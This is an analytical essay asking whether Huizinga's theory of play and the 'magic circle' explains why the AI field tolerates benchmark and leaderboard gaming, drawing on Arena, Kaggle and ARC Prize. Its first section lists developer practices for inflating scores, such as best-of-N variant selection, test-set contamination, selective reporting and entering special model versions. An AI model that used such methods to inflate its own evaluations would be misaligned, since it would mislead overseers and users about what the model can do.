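# AI leaderboards as games: does Huizinga's "magic circle" explain why benchmark gaming is tolerated?

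## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the practices called gaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. One benchmark might contain 500 school mathematics problems and measure the share a model answers correctly. Another might contain faults from real software and count how many a model repairs. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores, or by votes from users who compare the models' answers. Much of the competition is now between large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) note in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that these rankings can influence where developers invest their resources.

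Most modern AI models learn from examples, and a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep some of the data out of training and use it to test the model. The score on this held-out test set estimates how well the model would do on new cases of the same kind. The more the test data overlaps with the training data, the less reliable the estimate is.

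### How competition became the measure

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the habit of measuring by competition to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwriting and each tested its program on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky reran it on the cards, its accuracy was 19.6%. Bledsoe then tried the method on the same data, training on 40 of the writers and testing on the other ten. This was probably the first recorded split between training and test data. Highleyman regarded the collection as an incomplete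 and temporary standard.

The US government made the arrangement official. Funding for AI had collapsed in the 1970s after a run of projects fell far short of their promises. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), helped restore it on the condition that researchers work on a precisely defined task with shared data and have their results scored by a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under this system, later called the common task framework, funders no longer had to take researchers' word for their progress. Researchers complained at first that it was like being back in first grade, but soon they were scoring their own systems every hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) cites the linguist Mark Liberman's description of these cycles of training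 and testing as an addictive "gambling game".

The Netflix Prize added prize money and a live public ranking. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own, and released 100 million ratings for competitors to use. About 40,000 teams formed. Netflix scored their entries on one test set that competitors could access and on another that it kept private, so that nobody could tailor a program to the private data. The winning team, which reached the 10% target in 2009, had combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Nobody had cheated, so a score can stop reflecting practical usefulness even without gaming.

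### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A poem or a piece of advice cannot be marked against a fixed answer key. Arena, the best-known leaderboard for chatbots (earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena), uses people's votes instead. In the procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because visitors bring their own questions, there is no fixed set of questions for a model to memorise.

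Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which assigns each competitor one number, its rating, and chooses the ratings that together best fit all the votes. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

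The win probability depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and on this scale, which *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) also uses, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A tie counts as half a win for each side. On 22 November, the text leaderboard from Arena (2026), built from 9.2 million votes on 427 models, showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth with 1,507. The 20-point gap makes the exponent −0.05, which gives Carbon about a 53% chance of winning a vote between them. Its seven-point lead over the second-placed model gives it a 51% chance. Because the top models' ratings are so close, a few unearned points can change their order.

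Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group that founded the site, explains that it changed to Bradley-Terry because most models, unlike chess players, don't change in strength over the years, and because Arena has the full record of votes. The method therefore assumes that each name stands for one unchanging model. It also assumes that the recorded votes are a fair sample of the model's performance. Some gaming works by making one of these assumptions false.

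### The practices, from mild to fraudulent

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" as an umbrella term for strategic actions intended to improve a model's leaderboard position. Taken literally, that definition includes building a better model, so the term is more useful when limited to raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure, whether or not this breaks a written rule. The practices below are ordered roughly from mild to fraudulent, each with an invented example.

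A laboratory can tune its model against the test set without any bad intent. It might score two hundred versions of the model on the same 500 mathematics questions and keep every change that adds a point. No question enters the training data, but each score reveals a little about what this test rewards. After enough rounds, the model does better on those 500 questions than on similar ones it hasn't been scored on, an effect called adaptive overfitting. A standard textbook tells researchers to lock the test set in a "vault", but Campolo doubts that they take this advice very seriously.

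Best-of-N selection means scoring N versions of a model and publishing only the highest result. For example, a company might enter ten near-identical chatbots on Arena under code names, wait for the votes and release the one with the highest rating. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of ten will on average overstate the model's strength. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by entering two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on each rating was around 20 points, so the gap was noise. A developer free to discard the lower score could still have gained a higher rank from it.

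How much this raises a model's score is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, put the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and argued that it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since most of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers, according to its *FAQ*. They also disagree about what they are measuring. The simulated variants differ in real strength, so part of the gain comes from finding a better model, which LMArena regards as the purpose of a good benchmark. Only the part due to luck is gaming.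 Even 11 points of luck would have lifted the fifth-placed model to third on the November 2026 table.

A developer can select among tests as well as among models, for example by running thirty benchmarks and announcing only the nine on which its model leads. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) attributes such selective reporting to the pursuit of record scores. In a worse form, which *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) calls "silent subsetting," researchers run a model on part of a benchmark and report the result as if it covered the whole. According to that audit, they usually do this because the full set costs too much to run.

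A harness is the software, prompts and tools around a model during a test. A team can write a harness that knows one benchmark's file format and retries every failed answer, then publish its score beside that of a rival that had no such help. A harness can affect results greatly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that seven different models submitted byte-identical answers because the surrounding software had made the decisions that mattered. Whether using a special harness is gaming depends on what the team claims the score shows. The score may be accurate for a customer who buys the model and harness together for that kind of task, but not for one who buys the model alone.

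Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, as when a program that collects web pages for training picks up a forum where students have posted the exam with its answers. It can also be deliberate, as when an engineer adds the test file to the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) repeats a common description of training on the test set as the "cardinal sin" of evaluation, and cites work showing that filters that search for exact copies miss paraphrased questions. Writing training data to resemble the test closely falls between accident and fraud, and according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), it has effects similar to memorisation. The same paper concedes that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

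Entering a special version of a model under the product's name is a plainer deception. A company puts a chattier, more flattering version on Arena, and customers who download the model under that name get a different one. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of 30 April, explicitly requires a provider that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

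The most extreme practice is stealing the labels, as the field calls the correct answers. A contestant copies the hidden answer file from the organiser's server and writes a program that outputs those answers, so the score gives no information about ability.

A community's reaction to each practice may depend partly on whether the practice usually breaks a written rule and whether it works only if hidden. The verdicts below are inferences from how the practices work and from Arena's policy.

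| Practice | Usually breaks a written rule? | Works only if hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning against the test set | No, unless the organiser limits attempts | No |
| Best-of-N selection | No; Arena permits testing several variants | No, though readers who knew N could discount the score |
| Choosing which benchmarks to report | No | Partly: readers can notice a missing benchmark but not the missing score |
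| A harness built for one test | Only where the leaderboard prescribes a harness | No |
| Contamination | Yes if deliberate, no if accidental | Yes; a known leak discredits the score |
| A special version under a product's name | Yes on Arena | Yes |
| Stolen labels | Yes | Yes |

### What it means to tolerate gaming

A community tolerates a practice when it knows about the practice and could sanction it but does not. Undiscovered contamination therefore does not count as tolerated. Sanctions include removal from a leaderboard, rejection of a paper, dismissal and open rebuke by colleagues. Best-of-N selection on Arena meets the definition. Singh and colleagues described it publicly and asked the organisers to publish every score permanently. Arena's April 2026 policy still lets all providers test several variants before release, although it marks a score as preliminary until enough fresh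 votes arrive.

Tolerance is harder to judge in other cases. Researchers who suspect that a rival trained on test questions may keep quiet because they cannot prove it, so their silence is poor evidence of leniency. People can tolerate a secret practice only after someone exposes it, so the useful evidence is how organisers, employers and colleagues then respond. In some cases they have punished it severely. The claim that the field tolerates gaming therefore needs to be checked separately for each practice.

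The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga's theory of play, published in 1938, suggests an explanation for this tolerance where it is real. Huizinga described play as an activity with binding rules inside a marked-off space and time. Later scholars of games made his phrase "magic circle" into a technical term for that space. Huizinga also observed that players are more lenient towards the cheat, who breaks the rules while pretending to keep them, than towards the spoilsport, who openly refuses to play. Nobody appears to have applied this theory to AI leaderboards in print. The question is whether it predicts which kinds of gaming researchers tolerate, and whether that prediction still holds once the scores also guide funding, purchasing, deployment and law.

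## Huizinga's theory of play and the meaning of the magic circle

Johan Huizinga (1872–1945) was a professor of history at Leiden who made his name in 1919 with a book on the late Middle Ages. *Erasing the magic circle* (Calleja, 2012) traces his interest in play to that book, which argued that chivalry, whose ideals nobody could live up to, outlived the society that produced it because it resembled a game. *Homo Ludens* ("man the player") appeared in Dutch in 1938. Gombrich (1973), in *Huizinga's Homo ludens*, remembered Huizinga at that time as a "deeply troubled critic of civilization" rather than the writer of a historical bestseller.

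In the foreword to *Homo ludens*, Huizinga (1940) explained that he was asking how far culture itself has the character of play, not what place play has among other cultural activities. Later chapters apply the idea to law, war, poetry and philosophy. Twice, when Huizinga was to lecture abroad on the play element "of" culture, his hosts changed the title to "in" culture, and each time he changed it back. The English translation (Huizinga, 1949) nevertheless has "in Culture" in its subtitle.

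### The marks of play

Biologists and psychologists had explained play by its usefulness, such as burning off spare energy, training the young or relieving harmful impulses. Huizinga thought each explanation might be partly right, but that none explained why play is fun or why a gambler loses himself in his passion. He therefore tried to understand play as the player experiences it. He doubted that anyone could define play exactly, so he described its main characteristics, chiefly in social forms such as contests, performances and tournaments.

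Play is voluntary. Someone ordered to play can only imitate it, and an adult can always postpone or skip it. Huizinga makes an exception for play that has become a rite or ceremony, which involves obligation.

A player also knowingly steps out of ordinary life into a temporary sphere. Huizinga tells of a four-year-old boy who was playing trains at the front of a row of chairs. When his father hugged him, the boy asked him not to kiss the engine, because then the carriages wouldn't think it was real. He knew he was pretending, but the pretence mattered to him. Play can therefore be entirely serious. Footballers and chess players have no inclination to laugh, and any game can completely absorb its players. Stenros's *In Defence of a Magic Circle* cites the historian Robert Anchor, who asked how play and seriousness can be separate categories if play does not exclude seriousness. Huizinga calls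 them direct opposites only as a first impression, which he withdraws within the same paragraph.

Huizinga calls play disinterested because players stop pursuing food, money and other wants during a game, and the game is satisfying in itself. He accepts that play can benefit a community, but in ways other than supplying the necessities of life.

Every game begins and ends. People can then remember it, repeat it and hand it down, so that it becomes a tradition. A game also needs a playground, which players may mark off physically, as on a tennis court, or only in their minds.

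Inside the playground, the rules are absolutely binding and determine what counts. The smallest departure from them spoils the game, though Huizinga considers the spoilsport a greater threat than the cheat. Uncertainty about the outcome creates tension, which is greatest in gambling and athletics. Although Huizinga places play itself outside good and evil, he thinks this tension tests players morally, because they must keep to the rules even when they badly want to win.

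People who have played together often remain a group afterwards. They have been "apart together", in Huizinga's phrase, and may form a club, keep secrets or dress up to mark their difference from outsiders. He admits that not every bridge party leads to a club.

Huizinga condensed these marks into two definitions that do not quite match. One, on page 13 of the translation, includes the absence of profit and the secretive group. The other, on page 28, omits the group, adds tension and joy, and replaces the absence of profit with an aim that lies in the activity itself. McDonald writes in *Homo Ludens: A Renewed Reading* (2019) that game scholars have treated such summaries as checklists and then refuted them by finding a game that lacks one item. Professional sport is a standard counterexample, since its players face economic pressure to take part.

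McDonald considers this a misreading. He argues that the marks form a single structure of experience, so if one is missing, the activity stops being play for the player, even if it looks the same from outside. This fits Huizinga's aim of understanding play as the player does, but it makes the theory harder to test. An observer can see whether a contest has rules and an end, but has to ask the contestants whether they feel they have left ordinary life, or infer it from what they do.

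### The magic circle in Huizinga's list of playgrounds

The phrase "magic circle" first appears in the book as one example in Huizinga's list of places that are playgrounds "in form and function". The list also includes the card-table, the tennis court, the arena, the stage, the screen, the temple and the court of justice. In each place, special rules apply while people perform an act set apart from the rest of life.

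In *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle*, Zimmerman found the phrase "magic circle" on only six pages of the English edition of *Homo Ludens*. Three of these are in the opening chapter, and only one of those three uses is the metaphor that later scholars adopted, where Huizinga writes that the cheat still acknowledges the magic circle. But the count understates the idea's importance, since Stenros notes that a bounded space is a core feature of examples throughout the book.

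People act differently inside a playground in Huizinga's sense, but what happens there can still have consequences outside it. A court of justice, one of his examples, has its own dress, language and procedure, yet a defendant who loses there may go to prison.

### Stakes, prizes and wages

Huizinga writes in his summary that "no profit can be gained" by play, yet people play for money. He discusses this in his third chapter, *Play and Contest as Civilizing Functions*. The Greeks had separate words for child's play and contests, and some of their contests were deadly. Huizinga still counts contests as play because a contest begins and ends in itself, and its outcome contributes nothing to the group's survival. He tells of a Shah of Persia who declined an invitation to the races because he already knew that one horse runs faster than another. The result interests only the players and spectators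 who accept the rules.

For Huizinga, the phrase "there is something at stake" contains the essence of play. The stake is first of all success itself. By winning, a player shows superiority in the game and so seems superior in general. The winner also gains honour and esteem, which pass easily to the winner's group. Huizinga holds that players compete mainly to be first and to be honoured for it, and only secondarily to gain power.

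Play can also have material stakes, such as a gold cup, a shilling, a king's daughter or the player's own life. Huizinga distinguishes such rewards from ordinary earnings, writing that "We do not play for wages, we work for them," and he uses etymology to support the distinction. "Prize", "price" and "praise" all derive from the Latin *pretium*, but a prize belongs to play and a price to trade. "Wage" was once the same word as "gage", an object thrown down as a challenge, and only later came to mean pay.

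The difference between a stake and a wage partly explains how a game played for money can still fit Huizinga's idea of play. A player gains a stake by winning, and it marks the victory, while a wage pays for the activity, whoever wins. If one footballer in a match cares about the cup and another about his monthly salary, only the salary falls clearly outside Huizinga's idea of play. But a shilling won at cards is still a profit, and Huizinga never fully reconciles it with his definition. The French writer Roger Caillois later revised this part of the theory to accommodate gambling, arguing that gamblers may move money among themselves but produce nothing.

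The hope of gain does not separate play from business either. In *Play and Contest as Civilizing Functions* Huizinga compares a roulette player, who readily admits to playing, with a speculator on the stock exchange, who claims to perform an economic function. Both hope for gain, and he finds the difference in mentality "exceedingly small". Life insurance developed from bets that merchants in Genoa and Antwerp made on births, deaths and the outcome of voyages towards the end of the Middle Ages. The emperor Charles V was among the rulers who banned such bets as games of chance. People can therefore disagree about whether a transaction is play, and a later generation may classify it differently.

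### Sport, business and science

In the last chapter of *Homo Ludens*, Huizinga asks how much play remains in modern life. He finds less of it in sport than the size of the crowds suggests. Since the late nineteenth century, sport had become more systematic, with stricter rules and ever higher records. Organisers had also separated amateurs from professionals, who ranked lower in social standing but higher in ability. Huizinga thinks professionals lack the spontaneity and carelessness of true play, and that this affects amateurs too, because they feel inferior. Together, the two groups push sport away from play until it becomes "neither play nor earnest".

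Huizinga makes a similar complaint about bridge, which had acquired manuals, named systems and professional trainers, and which took up a great deal of ordinary players' mental effort. Organisation and excessive seriousness can take the play out of a game even for people who earn nothing from it.

Stenros recounts a finer distinction that the philosopher Bernard Suits drew in 1978 between playing and playing a game. If play means activity done only for its own sake, a professional athlete is not playing, but he is still playing a game as long as he accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A game can therefore continue after its participants stop playing it for its own sake.

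Huizinga saw business moving in the opposite direction. Trade statistics had introduced the sporting idea of the record, and companies competed for the highest turnover, the largest ship or the fastest crossing. Rivalry prevailed over usefulness, since experts considered smaller ships and aircraft more efficient. Some large firms also encouraged a spirit of play among their workers to raise output, which Huizinga describes as play becoming business.

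Huizinga denies that science is a game, even though each discipline has its own field and strict method. He argues that a game has no contact with any reality outside itself, whereas scientists constantly seek such contact when they apply their results and try to describe the world correctly. He adds that experience keeps correcting the rules of science, while changing the rules of a game spoils it.

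The argument about rules is weaker than the argument about reality. A new offside rule would ruin a football match already in progress, but football has changed the rule several times between seasons and survived. Science differs from football in its reasons for changing rules, since scientists have to abandon a method if it leads them to false conclusions, and an offside rule cannot be false.

Huizinga allows that scientists may play within the closed limits of their own method, building systems for pleasure or handling an experiment to suit the theory they intend to propose. He believes that others always detect this in the end. His examples include philologists who delight in risky etymologies and psychologists who use Freud's vocabulary too freely.

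Competition can also draw a scientist into play. Huizinga accepts that science has always involved argument between rivals, but he considers it a bad sign when the urge to get ahead of or crush a rival becomes too prominent in the work. He writes that a genuine seeker of truth cares little about such triumphs. He tentatively concludes that modern science is less likely to turn into play than Renaissance science was, as long as scientists keep to strict standards of accuracy and truthfulness.

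Huizinga uses the term "false play" for using the forms of play to conceal a social or political purpose. Writing in the 1930s, he regarded the mass parades and slogans of the time as childish rather than playful. True play, he insists, is its own aim and has nothing to do with propaganda. By this standard, a footballer who is openly paid may have lost the spirit of play but is not engaged in false play, because nobody is hiding the purpose. Huizinga ends by equating fair play with good faith, and he condemns the cheat together with the spoilsport, which is harsher on the cheat than he was in his opening chapter.

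### How game designers adopted the term

"Magic circle" acquired its technical meaning more than sixty years after Huizinga's book. In *This Is Not a Game*, a selection from their textbook *Rules of Play*, Salen and Zimmerman (2003) used the term as shorthand for the special place and time that a game creates. Their example is a backgammon set on a coffee table. While the set is just decoration, its pieces can lie anywhere, and some can be missing. Once two people sit down to play, they give the set a new meaning, and the position of every piece matters.

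Salen and Zimmerman described this circle as fragile. Players have to maintain it by continually signalling that they are playing, as a dog does when it nips another dog without really biting. Some games weaken the boundary on purpose. In Assassin, popular on American campuses in the 1970s and 1980s, players hunt one another with dart guns for days during their ordinary routines. In a game that promoted the film *A.I.*, clues appeared on websites that were not labelled as fiction, and players received phone calls at home and invitations to staged political rallies. One player wrote that blurring story and reality was exciting, but wondered where this left dull, everyday life.

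Zimmerman later admitted that he and Salen had "more or less invented the concept", combining ideas from Huizinga and Caillois with his own earlier teaching. A flaw in the textbook's version is therefore not necessarily a flaw in Huizinga's theory.

### The dispute over a sealed boundary

Much of the later criticism targeted the idea of a strict division between games and the rest of life. Some scholars find this idea in Huizinga himself. Aupers, in *Spiritual Play*, attributes to him a conception of play with "hermetically sealed boundaries". The anthropologist Thomas Malaby, who had studied backgammon gamblers in Greece, objected that any game can have important consequences. Even when no money is at stake, players may risk their status and relationships. Malaby's *Stopping Play* describes games as "domains of contrived contingency", meaning situations that people arrange to have uncertain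 outcomes. He sees games as closely connected with everyday life, although he elsewhere calls them "relatively separate" from it.

*There is No Magic Circle* (Consalvo, 2009) opens with a scene from an online game in which players publicly complained that a character named Kofgood was ruining their world's economy. He calmly completed his transactions and left, but the talk about him continued after the others had left too. Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life apply inside games, alongside the game's own rules and in competition with them.

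Other critics looked at what players experience. Copier found in *Beyond the Magic Circle* that role-players in World of Warcraft negotiate their play across the supposed boundaries between game and non-game, online and offline. Daniel Pargman and Peter Jakobsson interviewed dedicated computer gamers and observed them at home. They seldom found enchantment, and the gamers often played briefly while waiting for pasta to cook. This counts against the idea that play is enchanting more than against the idea that rules set it apart, since even a dull game has rules.

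In 2012 Zimmerman replied that nobody in game studies holds the view the critics were attacking. He had never supposed that a chess game between two friends is cut off from their friendship. Juul (2008), in *The Magic Circle and the Puzzle Piece*, had already pointed out that Salen and Zimmerman, like Huizinga, treat the circle as something players create.

Zimmerman's reply defends Huizinga, who counts a court of justice among his playgrounds, better than it defends the textbook *Rules of Play*. Stenros quotes a passage from the textbook that calls the space inside the circle "enclosed and separate from the real world", wording that invited the strict reading. Zimmerman also defends the circle as a tool that designers should value for its usefulness, not its truth. This protects it from refutation, but a concept that only helps people design games does not predict how players will behave.

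### The circle as a negotiated boundary

In 2014 Stenros proposed a narrower version of the magic circle that avoids most of the objections. He distinguishes a player's state of mind, the agreement among players and the arena, and argues that much of the confusion came from mixing them up. The state of mind is a feeling of safety that allows someone to be playful. The arena is a place or set of rules that a culture recognises as meant for play. A tennis court, for example, is an arena even when it is empty. Stenros keeps the name "magic circle" for the agreement, a social contract that people make and maintain by playing.

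A tennis professional who is worried about her mortgage may not feel playful, but the contract with her opponent still holds because both accept that a ball on the line is in. Stenros adds that if enough participants stop being playful, we may question whether the activity is still play, even if it is still a game. This is close to Huizinga's judgement on professional sport.

Under the contract, players should disregard some things. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that chess players treat a cardboard set and a gold one alike during a game. Players should also leave outside motives behind and keep events in the game from affecting their ordinary lives. They often fail, and Stenros notes that other players may then renegotiate the terms or pretend not to notice.

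Outsiders can recognise the contract too. The legal scholar Greg Lastowka points out that the law accepts violence in a boxing ring, and that courts enforce contract law but do not review referees' rulings. Stenros therefore describes the boundary as porous. Money, friendships and reputations change meaning as they cross it, and enough pressure from inside or outside can make it collapse.

A porous boundary fits the evidence better than a sealed one, but it is also harder to disprove. If players bring money and grudges into a game, a defender can call the boundary porous, and if they do not, the defender can say that it held. The idea makes predictions only if some observation would show that the circle is absent. The most promising evidence is the reasons participants give when they judge one another. A boxer who complains about a hard but legal punch gets little sympathy, whatever the punch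 does to his health or earnings. If boxers and officials begin to condemn legal punches because of the injuries they cause, the rules of the ring no longer settle whether a punch is acceptable, and the contract has begun to fail.

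## Does leaderboard competition meet the conditions of play?

An outside observer can check several of Huizinga's marks of play: whether people take part freely, whether the activity has its own time and place, whether the same rules bind everyone, and whether the outcome is uncertain. AI leaderboards differ on these points. A contest on the website Kaggle has a deadline and a hidden test set, Arena runs indefinitely, and a company that releases a model draws up its own table of scores. In each case, the possible players are the people who build and enter the models, not the models.

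### A contest with a deadline

On Kaggle, organisations set problems and anyone with an account can try to solve them. By the end of July 2026, the site's public archive held 18.7 million submissions to 11,930 competitions, according to *Stranded Credentials* (2026). Kaggle does not require anyone to enter, so its contests meet Huizinga's condition that play be free, except perhaps when an employer or teacher insists.

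*Fake or Real* (2025) describes a contest that the European Space Agency ran in 2025. Teams received pairs of texts and had to identify the real one in each pair. Kaggle scored every entry on 45% of the test texts and showed the result on a public leaderboard. It kept the scores on the other 55% for a private leaderboard, which competitors cannot see until the contest closes. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the private leaderboard alone determines the official winners.

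Each team could submit three entries a day, so it could get at most ninety public scores in thirty days. Before the closing date, it also had to choose no more than two entries for the final ranking. Without that rule, a team could submit ninety versions and keep whichever happened to do best on the hidden texts, which would be best-of-N selection. Kaggle counts the better of the chosen entries, so the rule limits N to two.

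In some contests, teams submit a program instead of a file of answers. Kaggle runs it on the hidden data, on a machine with no network connection, so the test questions cannot leak. *Stranded Credentials* dates the present form of these code contests to May 2019. Since then, between 11% and 22% of on-time entries have received no score because the program failed to run. A program must run to count, however good the idea behind it, which is a firmer boundary than most playgrounds have.

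The closing date also creates tension. Orr and Kang report that competitors kept refreshing the leaderboard in the last hours of the Netflix Prize. On Kaggle the hidden ranking adds suspense, although sources disagree about how much it usually differs from the public one. *Kaggle Chronicles* warns that teams can easily overfit to the public leaderboard, and highlights the contests with the largest gaps. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the public ranking predicted the hidden one remarkably well. Both can be right, since the largest gaps are not typical. Even when the two rankings match closely overall, the top few places can remain in doubt.

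Although each contest ends, Kaggle also keeps a permanent ranking of its members. A contest earns each member of a team

$$\frac{100000}{\sqrt{N_{\text{teammates}}}} \times \text{Rank}^{-0.75} \times \log_{10}(1+\log_{10} N_{\text{teams}}) \times e^{-t/500}$$

points, where $N_{\text{teammates}}$ is the size of the team, $N_{\text{teams}}$ is the number of teams and $t$ is the number of days since the deadline. Someone who beat 999 other teams alone would start with about 60,200 points, and a solo runner-up with about 35,800. The last factor halves these totals roughly every 346 days, so members who stop competing slide down the ranking. Huizinga expected a winner's honour to outlast the game, so the points do not disqualify the contest as play.

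Kaggle's rules are mostly fixed in advance, but some organisers leave themselves room for judgement. The ARC Prize is an annual contest in which programs solve puzzles by working out unfamiliar rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. For the 2026 edition, ARC Prize required teams to publish their code before receiving official private scores, and reserved the right to give more or fewer awards "based on the spirit of the prize". That last clause turns the expectation of good faith into a rule, but leaves competitors unsure exactly what it forbids.

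### Contests as a way of measuring

Sculley and colleagues define an AI competition as a contest in which independent teams attempt the same task in parallel, within a set period, and an objective measure ranks the results. They want the field to treat these competitions as the gold standard for evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

Sculley and colleagues argue that a traditional held-out test shows how well a model handles data like what it was trained on, whereas researchers testing generative AI hope to learn whether a model can handle a task unlike any it has met. Seeing the answer beforehand ruins such a test, just as it ruins a riddle. They therefore advise researchers to treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, publishing a fixed benchmark invalidates it, and researchers must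 give up some ability to repeat one another's tests to get results they can trust.

A contest reduces the problem by giving every team the new task at the same time. In the safest designs, the answers do not exist until after the deadline. CAFA 5, a contest to predict what proteins do, drew 1,625 teams, and its organisers scored them months later against newly published findings about those proteins. The Konwinski Prize freezes submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that programmers reported in the meantime.

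One objection is that a deadline shuts out good late entries. Sculley and colleagues reply that when they combined entries from finished contests, the result was little or no better than the top solutions, so the contests had extracted nearly everything the data offered. This answers the objection for ideas already in the contest, but not for a better model that appears a month later. Offline testing also excludes many leading models. Programs have no internet access while Kaggle scores them, so ARC Prize rules out systems such as GPT and Claude that work only through their developers' servers. The best-known commercial models therefore cannot enter the setting that looks most like a game.

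The researchers behind this proposal had all worked at Kaggle, so they were recommending their own product, but they are frank about its failures. In one contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so competitors could predict the answers from the files' timestamps.

For Huizinga, play has a separate place, a fixed end and rules that bind everyone. CAFA 5 had these features, and they also made its measurement more rigorous. Its scores depended on what proteins do, and Huizinga found this contact with outside reality in science but not in games. A contest can therefore meet the formal conditions of play and still be science.

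### A leaderboard without an end

Arena only partly meets the condition of freedom. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer test an unreleased model under a code name and withdraw it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it does not stop, and it publishes the score when the model has enough votes. The procedure for public models has no step at which the developer agrees to take part, so a company that lets anyone download its model could be ranked without having entered.

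A single blind vote resembles a small game, but many visitors come to Arena for help with their own work, and the site has moved voting further into ordinary use. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March 2026 the site has converted 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a chosen model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In May it began counting these votes in the rankings. Users can skip the vote, but those who vote may never have meant to judge a contest. Arena's leaderboard for models that carry out tasks with software tools also uses signs of user behaviour, such as file downloads and repeated attempts, so people can affect the ranking without voting.

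Competition on Arena has no set end. Arena adds new models almost daily, retires old ones and never declares a champion. Chess ratings also continue indefinitely, but they record finished games. Arena's individual comparisons finish too, but developers compete for a place in the ranking, where no result is final.

The rules change while the competition is running. On 30 September 2026 Arena revised its score for how well models respond to correction. The old score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. On 12 October Arena changed its measure of how reliably models use the command line, because the old one gave no credit for flawless work. Many models moved in the ranking. When Arena began to count votes from converted chats in May, it also planned to add the votes collected since March.

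Arena has also rewritten its entry conditions. The site's first written policy, published by its then operator LMSYS (2024), admitted models that people could download or use through a public service. In April 2026, Arena's policy still let developers choose a model's standing instructions, but the current version no longer includes the sentence allowing this. In its 2025 reply to critics, Arena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants before release, and it has since done so.

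Football officials can introduce new rules between seasons, but Arena has no seasons and sometimes applies a new rule to old results. Arena changes its rules because the old methods gave misleading answers, which resembles the reason Huizinga accepted for changing rules in science. The blind vote has remained, so the core of the game is more stable than the scoring. Still, Arena's organisers treat the leaderboard as a measuring instrument that they should repair, even if this changes the contestants' rankings.

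Leaderboard competition still has tension, but not equally for everyone. The public does not know where a new model will rank, though its developer may have a good idea because Arena privately shares the results of anonymous tests before release.

ARC Prize shows that these differences depend on how a benchmark is run as well as on the benchmark itself. Besides its Kaggle contest, it runs a standing leaderboard for commercial models. Its testing policy lets the foundation choose which models to test and requires a commercial provider's service to earn more than $10 million a month. The foundation sends puzzles to the providers' servers and acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it uses a different hidden set from the contest's. For its newest benchmark, it may test a model with both a standard harness and one that uses the provider's own features, and it reports the two results separately.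 It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, which gives the leaderboard something like sports seasons.

### Tables that companies draw up themselves

A company usually announces a new model on its own website, often with a table of benchmark scores. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements, 231 in all. They also classified each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, so they could compare that with how the developers described it.

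Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. These figures overstate how much the tables differ, because they count a benchmark that appeared once the same as one that appeared dozens of times, and because the sample includes image, audio and video models, which need different tests. The most common benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%. About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge. The companies therefore share a small core of benchmarks, and each adds others of its own choosing.

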